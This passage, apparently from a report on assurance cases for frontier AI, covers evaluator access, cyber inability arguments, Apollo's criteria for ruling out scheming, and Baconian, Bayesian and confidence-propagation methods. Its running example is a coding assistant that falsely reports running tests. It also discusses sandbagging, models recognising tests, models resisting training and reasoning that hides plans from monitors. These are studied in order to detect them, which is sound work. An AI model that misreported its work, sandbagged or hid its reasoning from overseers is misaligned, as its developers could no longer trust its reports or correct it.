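Outside experts also need access and the freedom to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its models from inside the company, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. One of the four, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest to something. These terms are better than silence, but readers still rely partly on OpenAI for evidence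 about the company.

### How published AI safety arguments handle doubts

The template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument for cyberattacks. It divides attacks into conventional and novel ones and breaks the conventional ones into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For each scenario, testers give the model security puzzles and compare its results with what attackers of different skill can do. The argument concentrates on the easiest scenarios, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with an advanced one. This assumption is reasonable for people, but language models can fail at easy tasks and succeed at harder ones, so the argument should include that possibility as a separate defeater.

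The template names eight other defeaters.

| Doubt | Suggested answer |
|---|---|
| Harm from a novel attack could outpace monitoring | None worked out |
| The developer has strong incentives not to shut the model down | None worked out |
| Governments may keep some methods of attack secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Testers may choose tasks that the model does badly | Outside validation or a task standard |
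| Combined scores may not reflect the full range of real ability | Outside validation or a task standard |
| Others may know better ways to bring out the model's abilities and keep them secret | Set cautious thresholds |
| Attackers may have better training data, or further training may fail to bring out an ability | Set cautious thresholds, for the first part only |
| A sudden jump in ability may let a model resist further training | Watch how ability grows across related models |

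All eight are undercutting defeaters. They do not include broken tasks or cheating, the two problems that distorted capability tests in 2026, although the template includes an independent review to catch errors in the testing. A cautious threshold leaves a margin but does not refute a doubt, and somebody must argue that the margin is wide enough. The template also gives no evidence for its assumption that poor technique and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

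Goemans and colleagues offer a template, so they do not claim to have settled these doubts for any real model. They say a full case would have to answer the ones they leave open. OpenAI has since determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so an inability argument is no longer available for that model. A developer in this position has to argue from safeguards or from the model's behaviour, where evaluation awareness matters far more.

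METR made a different kind of outside argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks from automating AI research or from spreading copies of the model beyond human control. It then argued that the new model was such an improvement, with a time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes and no risky changes in its design, access or training incentives. This argument combines a capability test with training records, and each provides evidence the other lacks. It also depends on a usable estimate of the time horizon, so the same premise would provide little support for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimates range from 11 to over 270 hours.

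For claims about scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four things that a developer must be able to say with confidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests do not suggest that it tends to do so.
3. It never attempted to do so during use inside the company.
4. Its developers would detect any reasoning about doing so.

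The claims draw on different kinds of evidence, but they are not independent. If the model's reasoning no longer reveals its plans, the fourth claim is false, and the clean record supporting the third claim may only mean that problems went unnoticed.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on training are further from a finished argument. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation, and many of the measures address doubts. Unalterable transcripts address the possibility that a person or an agent has changed the record. Blocking thresholds for test recognition address the possibility that good results come from models that recognize they are being tested. Writing an assurance case would mean stating these doubts and then checking whether each measure removes them. A threshold, for instance, needs evidence that developers can measure test recognition accurately.

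The sources also disagree about whether such arguments should state their conclusions as numbers. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 safety case sketches that a full safety case would ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues use a verbal threshold, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because a figure would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. Their caution seems right for capability tests at present, given what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

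### The missing-design objection

Even if a developer answered every doubt about the tests, Bloomfield and Rushby's objection that a learned system may lack the structure that could explain why it is safe would still stand. Nobody can yet point to the part of a language model that makes it report truthfully, the way an engineer can point to the valve that prevents a boiler from bursting.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a way round the problem. Someone assuring a system after it has been built can either find reasons why it has the required property or place it in an architecture where it needs little or no trust. The lack of structure is an obstacle only to finding reasons within the model. For the coding assistant, an ordinary program could record every command and attach the test results directly to the report. The claim that users receive accurate test results would then depend on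 a simple program that engineers can inspect.

This is the best reply to the objection because it gives the kind of reason Bloomfield and Rushby ask for. But it covers only facts that a simple program can record. Such a program cannot detect whether the assistant has left out an obstacle, misdescribed its approach or called a weak solution adequate. It can check less of the assistant's report when the user gives the assistant more freedom.

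Training is arguably a form of design too, and Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover the whole of development. A developer who checked every training report against the logs and penalised false ones can cite this as a design decision that favours honesty. It is a reason to expect truthful reports, but a weaker one than in the case of the valve, because people have observed that such training tends to produce honesty but don't understand the mechanism. The developer still needs evidence that the penalty had the intended effect on the finished model.

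### Doubts that several kinds of evidence share

The five lines of evidence about the coding assistant are less varied than they look. If the graders checked the honesty tests and the training reports against the same logs that the auditors read, and the researchers who studied the internals used sessions from the honesty tests, a gap in the logs would undermine every line except the users' complaints. Everyone could also miss an obstacle that a report leaves out, because graders, auditors and users all tend to judge what a report contains.

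The table shows which doubts would affect each line of evidence. If a row shows one doubt affecting several lines, that doubt is a shared defeater, and those lines cannot count as independent support. The table also shows which checks would help most. For example, recording a sample of sessions with separate software would test the logs that four lines depend on, while finding out why users don't complain would help only one line.

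| Doubt | Honesty tests | Log audits | Study of internals | User complaints | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People overlook omissions in reports | Undermines | Undermines | Undermines | Undercuts | Undermines |
| The evidence comes from an earlier version | Undermines | Undermines | Undermines | Undermines | Undermines |
| The logs lack some actions | Undermines | Undermines | Undermines | – | Undermines |
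| The assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test | Undercuts | – | Undercuts | – | Undercuts |
| The sessions examined were all short | Undercuts | – | Undercuts | – | Undercuts |
| The internal signal tracks something else | – | – | Undermines | – | – |
| Users notice false reports but do not complain | – | – | – | Undercuts | – |

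## Baconian probability and the counting of defeaters

The table lists seven doubts about the coding assistant. A developer who had resolved four of them would probably like to report this as a score, as the SEI authors did when they graded the keypad claim 4|6. They took the notation from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, but they turned i|n into a count, whereas Cohen used it for a position in an order.

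### Cohen's method of relevant variables

Cohen's main example is the zoologist Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on a piece of blue cardboard and tested whether bees would return to it. Their return alone proves little, because smell or shape might have guided them. He therefore varied the shape, odour and other features of the food source to see whether any of these explained the bees' behaviour better than colour did.

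Cohen turned this into a general procedure, the method of relevant variables. Each field of inquiry has a list of variables, each a kind of circumstance that has falsified at least one generalisation in the field. Investigators use experience to order the list, starting with the variable most likely to falsify a generalisation. They then design a series of tests, t₁ to tₙ. According to Levi's (2008) British Academy memoir, *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, the first test examines cases under normal circumstances. The second varies the first variable on the list, the third varies that one together with the next, and so on. Because each test includes the earlier ones, a hypothesis that passes t₃ must also pass t₁ and t₂. If tᵢ is the last test it passes, its grade of support is i|n.

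A hypothesis that passes t₃ and fails t₄ keeps the grade 3|n. It is false as a universal statement, but the evidence still supports it in the circumstances the first three tests covered. Levi connects this with Cohen's view that when an observation seems to contradict a well-established law, scientists should usually keep the law and try to state more accurately where it applies.

Repeating a test can lower a grade but never raise it. If the hypothesis fails a second run of t₃, the grade falls to 2|n, but passing t₃ a thousand more times would leave it at 3|n, because repeating t₃ doesn't introduce the variable that t₄ adds.

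### Grading two models

The developer of the coding assistant could grade two candidate models this way. The claim is that, in every kind of session, fewer than 5% of a model's reports are false. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests four variables, in this order: task length, language, pressure to succeed, and signs of being tested. The order and the results below are invented.

| Test | What the developer varies | Model A | Model B |
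|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | Nothing (short tasks in English, no pressure, obvious tests) | Passes | Passes |
| t₂ | Task length | Passes | Passes |
| t₃ | Task length and language | Passes | Passes |
| t₄ | Task length, language and pressure to succeed | Passes | Fails |
| t₅ | All four variables | Fails | Fails |

Model A has the grade 4|5 and model B has 3|5, so the evidence supports the claim better for A.

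The claim concerns a rate, so each test needs a sample. If a model gives 59 truthful reports in a row under one set of conditions, the developer can rule out a rate of untruthful reports of 5% or more under those conditions with about 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). With two settings for each variable, t₁ has one set of conditions and t₅ has sixteen, so the minimum sample grows from 59 runs to 944. Cohen treated sample size and grade separately. A developer can always run more tests, but may still be unable to reach a higher grade, because the grade also depends on whether the claim holds when the next variable changes.

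Suppose model B fails only under pressure and reports just as truthfully when nothing suggests a test. If the developer had put signs of testing fourth and pressure fifth, B would have passed the fourth test and A would have failed it, giving grades of 4|5 for B and 3|5 for A. Graydon considers a perfect order unnecessary, because any fixed order gives a valid ranking and a good one mainly reduces the number of tests needed. That is true of comparisons within one order, but here two reasonable orders favour different models, so the developer should publish the reasons for the order.

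### Why a grade is a rank

Model A's grade is one step above model B's, but the grades only rank support and don't measure the size of a step. The move from 3|5 to 4|5 may represent more evidence than the move from 1|5 to 2|5, or less. Cohen considered measuring support by the number of tests passed but rejected the idea, partly because some variables falsify far more hypotheses than others. Whether a bird is mating, for example, is probably more relevant to claims about its plumage than the temperature is. A patient's medical history may be more relevant to claims about a drug's toxicity than whether she is pregnant. A hypothesis that survives testing on one powerful variable may therefore have better support than one that survives testing on several weak ones.

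Grades from different fields cannot be compared either. A grade of 0|n always means that the hypothesis has shown no resistance to falsification, and n|n means full resistance to the recognised variables. The grades between them depend on which variables are on the list and how hard they are to withstand. If the developer grades the assistant 3|5 for honesty and 3|5 for resistance to misuse by hackers, it does not follow that the two claims have equal support. Nor can a regulator require "at least 4|5" for every claim and expect the same rigour each time.

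### Conjunction and negation

Cohen called ordinary probability "Pascalian", after the mathematician Blaise Pascal, and his own kind "Baconian". The two follow different rules.

| | Ordinary probability | Baconian probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | P(A) × P(B given A) | The lower of the two grades |
| Not A | 1 − P(A) | 0 if A has any support |
| Meaning of 0 | A is ruled out | Nothing yet supports A |
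| A and not A both 0 | Impossible | Allowed, when no evidence favours either |

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, uses a lawsuit to explain why he gave up the ordinary rule for negation. A thousand people are in the seats at a rodeo, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say whether a particular spectator paid, so the probability that he did not is 0.501. If a civil court needs only a balance of probability, the organisers can win against him and, by the same reasoning, against everyone else there. They could then collect a thousand admission fees even though 499 people have already paid.

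Cohen traces the problem to the assumption that whatever merit one side's case lacks, the other side's case has. He would have the two sides compete on the strength of their cases instead. The organisers have no evidence about this spectator in particular, and the weakness of his defence does not make up for that. A higher threshold would not solve the problem. If only 49 people had paid, the probability against each spectator would be 0.951, and a 95% standard would lead to the same injustice. According to *Cohen on Inductive Probability and the Law of Evidence* (2022), Cohen's book sets out six paradoxes for mathematical probability in court.

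A fair lottery with a thousand tickets causes similar trouble for the ordinary rule for conjunction. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every claim this probable, and whatever follows from those claims together, must conclude that no ticket will win. Levi explains that on Cohen's scale "this ticket will lose" and "this ticket will win" both have grade 0, so a reasonable person suspends judgement about both.

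The rule of the lower grade is convenient for assurance cases because a parent claim that follows from ten subclaims inherits the grade of the weakest. However, the lowest grade does not reflect how small risks accumulate. If ten independent subclaims each have an ordinary probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.60, yet the lowest grade would be the same for one subclaim as for ten. The rule also makes sense only if all the subclaims are graded on the same scale, which they rarely are in a case that combines test results with audits and training records.

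### Schum's chains of inference

Cohen graded single inferences. Schum, who studied evidence in law, extended the method to chains of them, and Graydon describes his example of a witness who testifies that an event happened. Three steps lead from the testimony to the event:

1. The witness believes what they say (veracity).
2. The belief matches what their senses recorded (objectivity).
3. Their senses recorded the event correctly (observational sensitivity).

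Each step has its own list of questions that a lawyer might ask. An assessor grades the first step by the questions that have favourable answers, accepts its conclusion at that grade, and goes on to the next step.

Testimony of this kind includes a user's complaint that the coding assistant claimed to have run tests when it had not. Suppose the developer has six questions about the user's veracity, four about objectivity and five about observational sensitivity, such as whether the user could see which commands the assistant ran. If the complaint reaches ranks 4, 3 and 2, two questions remain open after the first step, three after the second and six after the third. Accepting the complaint means assuming that the answers to those six would not change the conclusion. In an earlier version, Schum gave one extra point of credit at each step, which would make the complaint's grade at least 12|18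 but leave the difference between the two numbers at six.

These sums are puzzling, because Schum also insists that Baconian probabilities are ranks and cannot be combined algebraically. Graydon suggests reading the counts as an illustration and keeping the three ranks separate. A complaint with ranks (4, 3, 2) then has at least as much support as one with (3, 3, 1), because none of its ranks is lower. It cannot be compared with a complaint ranked (5, 1, 4), which does better on two steps and worse on the other. Counting open questions would put the (5, 1, 4) complaint ahead, with five against six, even if its three unanswered questions about objectivity were the most serious of all.

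### From a rank to a count

In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues describe Cohen's i|n as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. Graydon points out that this omits three of Cohen's conditions: investigators design the tests for a particular class of hypotheses, order the tests by relevance, and make each test include the earlier ones. Without those conditions, 2|4 may refer to any two of the four doubts.

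A count allows addition, which a rank does not. Suppose two subclaims have grades i|m and j|n, and the parent claim has p further defeaters of its own, k of which are eliminated. If no defeater occurs twice, the parent's grade is

(i + j + k) | (m + n + p).

In the example of the four-block program, one successful test eliminated three of the four rebutting defeaters. The only undercutting defeater was also eliminated, because the rule of inference was true by definition. The fourth rebutting defeater and three undermining doubts about the test result remained, so four of the eight defeaters were eliminated, written 4|8. This cannot be reduced to 1|2, because the second number is the number of doubts considered.

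When two subclaims share a defeater, Goodenough and colleagues count it once in the parent claim's grade. This prevents double counting but ignores how much damage the defeater could do. For example, a gap in the coding assistant's logs and users' failure to complain would each count as one doubt.

Goodenough and colleagues defend the count by comparing it with ordinary probability. If each block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an egregious error, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996 before any test and 0.999 afterwards, so the test seems to add little. The count of rebutting defeaters rises from 0|4 to 3|4, which they consider more informative about why the test should increase confidence. The count is more informative about coverage, but unlike the probability, it does not reflect the fact that such errors were unlikely from the start.

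### Counts as beta distributions

Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, took the count a step further. A beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, often used to describe uncertainty about a probability. Two parameters, α and β, determine its shape. A larger α moves the curve towards 1, a larger β moves it towards 0, and it becomes narrower as their sum grows. Duan and colleagues set

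α = doubts eliminated, β = doubts remaining.

Their example is an assurance case arguing that an X-ray scanner will not expose people to too much radiation. The argument about its software scores 11|13 and the one about its timer interlock 5|17, which add up to 16|30. The curve for the whole case therefore has α = 16 and β = 14, with a mean of 16/30, or about 0.53. They measure uncertainty by the distance between the curve's two inflection points, here about 0.19.

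The mapping distinguishes 8|10 from 4|5. Both curves have a mean of 0.8, but the one for 8|10 is narrower, and Duan and colleagues take this to mean higher confidence because the people making the case have found and resolved more doubts. That would be reasonable if the doubts were like repeated trials. When a statistician uses a beta distribution for a coin, each toss has the same chance of heads and so provides the same kind of information. In the keypad example, the doubts about the logs and the users have no common chance of being eliminated, and whoever wrote the case chose how many to list.

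The mapping gives even odder results at the extremes. When no doubts remain, β is 0, and Duan and colleagues describe the result as a spike at 1, or full confidence. A case whose only doubt was trivial and had been refuted would therefore get full confidence. By the same reasoning, a case in which nobody has yet eliminated any doubts would have a spike at 0, as if unanswered doubts were evidence against the claim. Yet Goodenough and colleagues stress that 0|n does not mean the claim is disproved.

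### Graydon's critique and the reply

Graydon objects to all such counts because defeaters differ in importance. He imagines a claim about software that rests on test results, and two reasons to doubt it. The engineers may have tested the wrong version, or random bit flips in memory may have corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. Nobody can rule out the second, but it is so remote that some readers would find it absurd. Eliminating either doubt gives the claim a Baconian probability of 1|2, although the case is much weaker if the first doubt remains open.

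The score also depends on how an analyst divides the doubts. The SEI example program has four blocks but only two possible paths through them, and the successful test follows one path. An analyst who lists a doubt for each block gets 3|4, while one who lists a doubt for each path gets 1|2, even though the evidence is the same and neither is trying to mislead anyone. The difference becomes large in Duan and colleagues' mapping, where the curve for 1|2 is flat and has half its area above 0.5, while the curve for 3|4 has 87.5% of its area there.

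Goodenough and colleagues knew of both problems. They reply that scores like 3|4 and 1|2 should not be compared, and that in this example one doubt remains either way. As with the keypad, they want developers to concentrate on the residual doubt. They also expect developers to leave out unimportant defeaters, just as nobody adds extremely unlikely hazards to a safety case to take credit for removing them.

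The advice to concentrate on residual doubt is sound, but following it means giving up the Baconian score. The number of remaining doubts also depends on how an author divides them, so a reviewer has to read them rather than count them. Trusting developers to omit trivial defeaters does not solve this, because honest analysts can still divide the same doubt differently.

Graydon allows that most defeaters in real cases might be similar enough in importance for a count to be useful. In 2016 he knew of no study that had tested this. Supporters would have to show that the benefit of using the count outweighs the harm done when a weaker argument gets a higher score. Until then, he asks them to give the count another name and to tell readers that its validity has not been established. He is more favourable to a method that records doubts and the reasons for accepting them without any number, though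 he was one of its four proposers.

More elaborate methods had the same gap. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve techniques, including an earlier one by Duan and colleagues. They found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results, and they constructed examples of implausible results from nine of them. Later work on eliminative argumentation does not necessarily fill the gap. The study of the collider at CERN, for instance, examined what share of the relevant doubts the team had found, but a team can find nearly all of them and still have a score that is a poor guide to confidence. To validate the count, researchers could score a large set of old cases without knowing what happened to the systems, then check whether claims with higher scores were true more often.

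### Whether confidence needs a second scale

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how strongly evidence favours a claim from how complete the evidence is, and the case for keeping a Baconian scale beside ordinary probability rests on this distinction. Keynes called completeness "weight", and Grigorova and Maibaum, in *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, quote his description of it as a balance between "relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance". They think a Baconian scale suits weight best because it reflects how many of the relevant tests have been performed. They would use ordinary probability alongside it wherever the events are not one of a kind and there is enough information.

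Bayesians, who treat all support as probability and update it as evidence arrives, doubt that a second scale is needed. Eagle (2023) argues that the probability of a hypothesis given the total evidence represents its overall support, and that many accepted rules of scientific method can be reconstructed this way.

Cohen's point about repetition is one such rule. Suppose the developer gives the coding assistant an 80% chance of meeting its target, a 10% chance of misreporting in every kind of session and a 10% chance of misreporting only in long ones. A convincing set of short tests rules out misreporting in every kind of session and raises the chance that the assistant meets its target to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 89%. Further short tests add nothing, and only long ones can remove the remaining doubt. Ordinary probability gives the result Cohen wanted, although Levi reports that Cohen compared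 such accounts of varied evidence with his own and thought them inferior.

Probability can represent weight as well. Suppose the developer estimates that two models each have a 50% chance of reporting truthfully on a new kind of task. For the first there are no data, and for the second there are 98 trials, half of them truthful. If both estimates started from a flat beta distribution, one more truthful report would raise the first to 67% and the second to only 50.5%. The two figures of 50% looked alike, but the second is much harder to move. (The beta distribution is appropriate here because it is counting trials.)

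This reply is mathematically correct. But if the 98 trials were all short, the developer must also estimate the probability that long sessions are different, and someone has to think of that possibility first. Cohen's method at least requires a list of the variables, so a grade of 1|5 shows that four tests are missing. A Bayesian can keep the same list, so the practical disagreement is about whether anyone can assign sensible probabilities to its items or can only rank them.

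The philosopher John Norton rejects the assumption that one calculus must be right for all induction. He argues in *Why Not Bayes* that any calculus of induction must rule out more than logical contradictions, since otherwise it would not support any inductive conclusions. These further restrictions are factual assumptions, which may be true in one domain and false in another. The facts of a domain therefore determine which calculus applies there, and in some domains perhaps none does.

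Norton illustrates the danger with the "doomsday argument". Our world has lasted t years. If its total lifespan is T years, the argument assumes we are equally likely to be in any of those years, so the probability of being in year t is 1/T. A lifespan of t is therefore ten times as probable as a lifespan of 10t, if the two were equally probable beforehand. Norton thinks this evidence is too thin to justify such a strong conclusion, and blames the use of probabilities that no facts support. A Bayesian could blame the starting probabilities instead, but would then need a source for better ones.

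Norton calls Bayesian methods "a wonderful instrument" where the facts support them. If the developer draws sessions at random from the assistant's real use, the sampling justifies a probability for the rate of false reports. No comparable fact yet justifies a precise probability that a new model will behave differently when it stops recognising tests. Norton's argument applies equally to Cohen's calculus, which needs an established list of variables and some experience of their relative importance. Cohen claimed only that his calculus suits some domains.

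The developer also has to decide whether to release the assistant, and a rank is of limited use for that. A rank can show which of two models has better support on the same tests, but a grade of 4|5 cannot be multiplied by the harm a false report would do. A developer who wants to weigh that harm against the benefits of release therefore needs at least a rough probability.

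## Weighing one piece of evidence and carrying confidence up the argument

To estimate a probability for the top claim, the developer has to start at the bottom of the argument and judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports the claim directly above it. The developer can then combine these judgements step by step up to the top claim.

### How much one test adds

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 95% chance that the coding assistant is truthful, and the assistant then passes an honesty test. Truthful models pass this test 98% of the time and untruthful ones 70% (the figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, because a pass is 1.4 times as probable from a truthful model as from an untruthful one. By Bayes' theorem, the developer multiplies the odds that the assistant is truthful by this ratio. A 95% chance is odds of 19 to 1, which become 26.6 to 1, or about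 96.4%.

The developer could now write that, given the test result, the assistant is 96% likely to be truthful. That would be correct, but it would credit the test with a belief that the developer held almost as firmly before running it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish confidence in a claim from confidence that the evidence justifies it. To judge the justification they use confirmation measures, of which these are three (C is the claim and E the evidence):

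Keynes: log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Kemeny and Oppenheim: [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

Keynes's measure, from 1921, compares belief in the claim after the evidence with belief before it. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and comes from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, from 1952, uses the same two probabilities but always lies between −1 and 1. All three are zero when the evidence is irrelevant to the claim and negative when it counts against the claim.

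The table shows their values, using natural logarithms, for the weak test above and for a stronger test that untruthful models pass 5% of the time.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | 0.95 becomes | Keynes | Good | Kemeny and Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the weak test | 1.4 | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Passes the strong test | 19.6 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 2.98 | 0.90 |
| Fails the weak test | 0.067 | 0.559 | −0.53 | −2.71 | −0.88 |

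The two passes leave the developer with similar probabilities, 0.964 and 0.997, although one test is far more informative than the other. Good's measure shows the difference clearly. Keynes's is small for both because a claim that starts at 0.95 can rise only to 1, which limits the measure to log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Although a pass on the weak test adds little, the last row gives a reason to run it, since a failure would have cut the developer's confidence almost to an even chance.

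Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, yet the probability is still only about 9%. People asked for this probability answer 85% on average. Psychologists usually attribute the error to people ignoring how rare the disease is. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the explanation that people are judging how strongly the test supports the diagnosis instead of how probable the disease is. Safety case reviewers should ask for both the strength of the evidence and the probability of the claim.

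The measures do not always rank evidence in the same order, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. They see an advantage in having several, because each requires different judgements. To use Good's measure, an assessor must estimate how often an untruthful model would pass, which an author who believes the model is truthful may never have considered. With Keynes's measure, an assessor can check whether the estimates are consistent, since P(C | E) / P(C) must equal P(E | C) / P(E). Suppose an assessor gives the assistant a 95% chance of being truthful, estimates that truthful models pass 98% of the time, and puts the overall chance of a pass at 90%. The probability that the assistant is truthful, given a pass, would then be 0.95 × 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.03. No probability can exceed 1, so at least one of the estimates is wrong.

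Evidence that agrees with a claim can count against it. Good imagined that we live in one of two worlds. One has a hundred black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has a thousand black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the observation is evidence against "all ravens are black". An author who only counted agreeing cases would treat it as support.

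Evidence can also make a compound claim more probable without supporting every part of it. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, but the probability that it is red remains one half. Similarly, passing short tests makes it more probable that the coding assistant is truthful "in short and long sessions", even though the tests provide no information about long ones. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want evidence for every part of a compound claim.

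All of this depends on figures such as 98% and 70%. To estimate how often untruthful models pass, the developer needs some models known to be untruthful, perhaps copies trained to misreport. Barrett and colleagues observe that Bloomfield and Rushby do not explain how experts should arrive at such values or say how high a measure must be. Bloomfield and Rushby do not want a fixed numerical test. They are content for assessors to think informally about prior beliefs and rival claims, and to use numbers for experiments. Once the assessors accept a piece of evidence, they use the ordinary probability P(C | E) in later calculations.

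### Claims that must all hold

Most steps in an assurance argument need several claims to be true together. Take a step that rests on one subclaim S and one side-claim W. The probability that both are true is

P(W and S) = P(W) × P(S | W).

If the two are independent, P(S | W) is the same as P(S), and the developer can multiply the separate figures. This is the product rule, and it extends to any number of independent claims. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the rule can be reasonable even for related claims, because an assessor who judges S within a sound case already takes the rest of the case to be true and so is estimating P(S | W). That holds only if assessors do think this way, and someone who estimates S from a test report may not have W in mind.

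The other rule starts from doubt, which here means one minus the probability of a claim. The step fails if either claim is false, and

P(not W or not S) = P(not W) + P(not S) − P(not W and not S).

The last term cannot be negative, so the doubt about the pair is at most the sum of the separate doubts. With n claims, this gives

P(all n claims) ≥ (sum of their probabilities) − (n − 1),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the sum of doubts.

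The derivation of this lower bound assumes nothing about how the claims are related. Only the product needs the claims to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues state that both do. The doubt about the claims taken together equals the sum of the individual doubts when no two of the claims can be false together, not when the doubts are independent, as they also write. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, confirm that the sum of doubts applies to correlated claims and identify it as a standard result, the Fréchet lower bound.

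The correction matters for AI models because their evidence often has shared defeaters. Suppose the coding assistant's case needs two claims, that the graders scored the honesty tests correctly and that the log audits missed nothing, and each has a probability of 0.9. If the only thing that could falsify either claim is a gap in the logs that would falsify both, the probability that both are true is 0.9. If the claims are independent, it is 0.81. If they can never both be false, it is 0.80. The lower bound of 0.80 is not too high in any of these cases, whereas the product, 0.81, is too low in the first and slightly too high in the third. The probability that all the claims are true can never exceed the probability of the weakest one, a limit that resembles Cohen's rule of the lower grade.

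### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of the cyberattack case described earlier, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on three others, each with its own side-claim about the evidence. The seventh component is a side-claim that connects those three claims to the one they support.

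| Component | Probability from the evidence | Its side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day after that | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| These three claims are enough | – | 0.8 |

The values are invented for illustration. Multiplying all seven gives about 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues also report as 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts gives a lower bound of zero.

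They then asked how probable the components would have to be for 95% confidence in the claim. If all seven have the same probability p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give p of about 0.993. The two rules almost agree because multiplying probabilities has nearly the same effect as adding doubts when the doubts are small. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for any of the components. One of them is a forecast of what executives would do when shutting down the model would cost the company money. The fragment is also a small part of a much larger case, and 95% may be too low for a serious risk.

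If each step of the argument is deductive, these figures are lower bounds on confidence in the claim, and the real figure may be much higher. They do not mean that the developer would probably fail to act in time. A lower bound of zero gives no information, since every probability is at least zero. The 0.17 is the probability that all seven components are true, but the claim above them could be true even when one of them is false. For example, if monitoring took two days to detect an attack and the staff revised the safety case in three, the developer would still meet the seven-day limit.

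The product also ignores how the components are related. Barrett and colleagues mention that monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget, a team and research. All three would therefore probably be done well or badly together, depending on whether the safety team is well funded or neglected. This dependence makes the product too low, but it also means that one budget cut could weaken all three at once.

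### Why a more thorough case can score lower

Under both rules, every extra claim that is in any doubt lowers the total. Suppose a step has three subclaims and a side-claim, each with a probability of 0.99. Their product is 0.96. If each of those four rests on four more claims, also at 0.99, the figure falls to 0.85. A third level lowers it to 0.53 and a fourth to 0.08 (0.99²⁵⁶), so a case with 256 excellent pieces of evidence would score far lower than one with four.

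Part of this penalty comes from stating assumptions explicitly. Suppose the coding assistant's developer presents four claims at 0.95 each and reports a total of 0.81. A reviewer points out that the argument also needs the assistant to behave with users as it does in tests. The developer adds this as a side-claim at 0.7, and the total drops to 0.57. The new figure is better because the old one treated an unstated condition as certain. But anyone comparing two cases by their totals would favour the one that left the condition out.

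Sometimes, though, extra steps do justify more confidence. The standard for software in commercial aircraft requires engineers working at its three most demanding levels to write both high-level and low-level requirements. At the next level down, they write only the high-level ones and argue straight from the code to those. The longer route needs more evidence, but each step is small enough for engineers to check well. Bloomfield and Rushby accommodate this with an adjustment factor f for the strength of a step's justification:

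confidence in the claim = f × confidence in everything beneath it.

Suppose one large step rests on evidence with a probability of 0.95 and has a factor of 0.8, for a total of 0.76. Two smaller steps, each with its own evidence at 0.95 and a factor of 0.98, give about 0.87. The longer argument now scores higher, as it should. But the result depends on the chosen factors, and an author who can choose them after seeing the total can reach almost any total. Bloomfield and Rushby also let assessors override a calculated value by hand. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and make assessments hard to compare, and they suggest limiting them or at least requiring a written justification.

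Bloomfield and Rushby consider why aircraft are so safe when these rules would give them such low scores. They answer that an aircraft's control system reads its sensors many times a second and corrects a small error within the next few cycles, while duplicate systems outvote a faulty one. The general formulas do not account for these protections. A language model developer cannot assume the same protection. If the coding assistant falsely reports that it ran the tests, nothing corrects the report unless somebody has built a check for it.

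By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. Both rules give very low figures near the top of an argument and hardly respond to its structure. Their new method chooses a formula according to why a step has several subclaims. Some subclaims cover different circumstances, while others are different ways of addressing the same concern. In the second case, confidence may rise on the way up. The old calculation is still right for some steps.

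### A panel of language models

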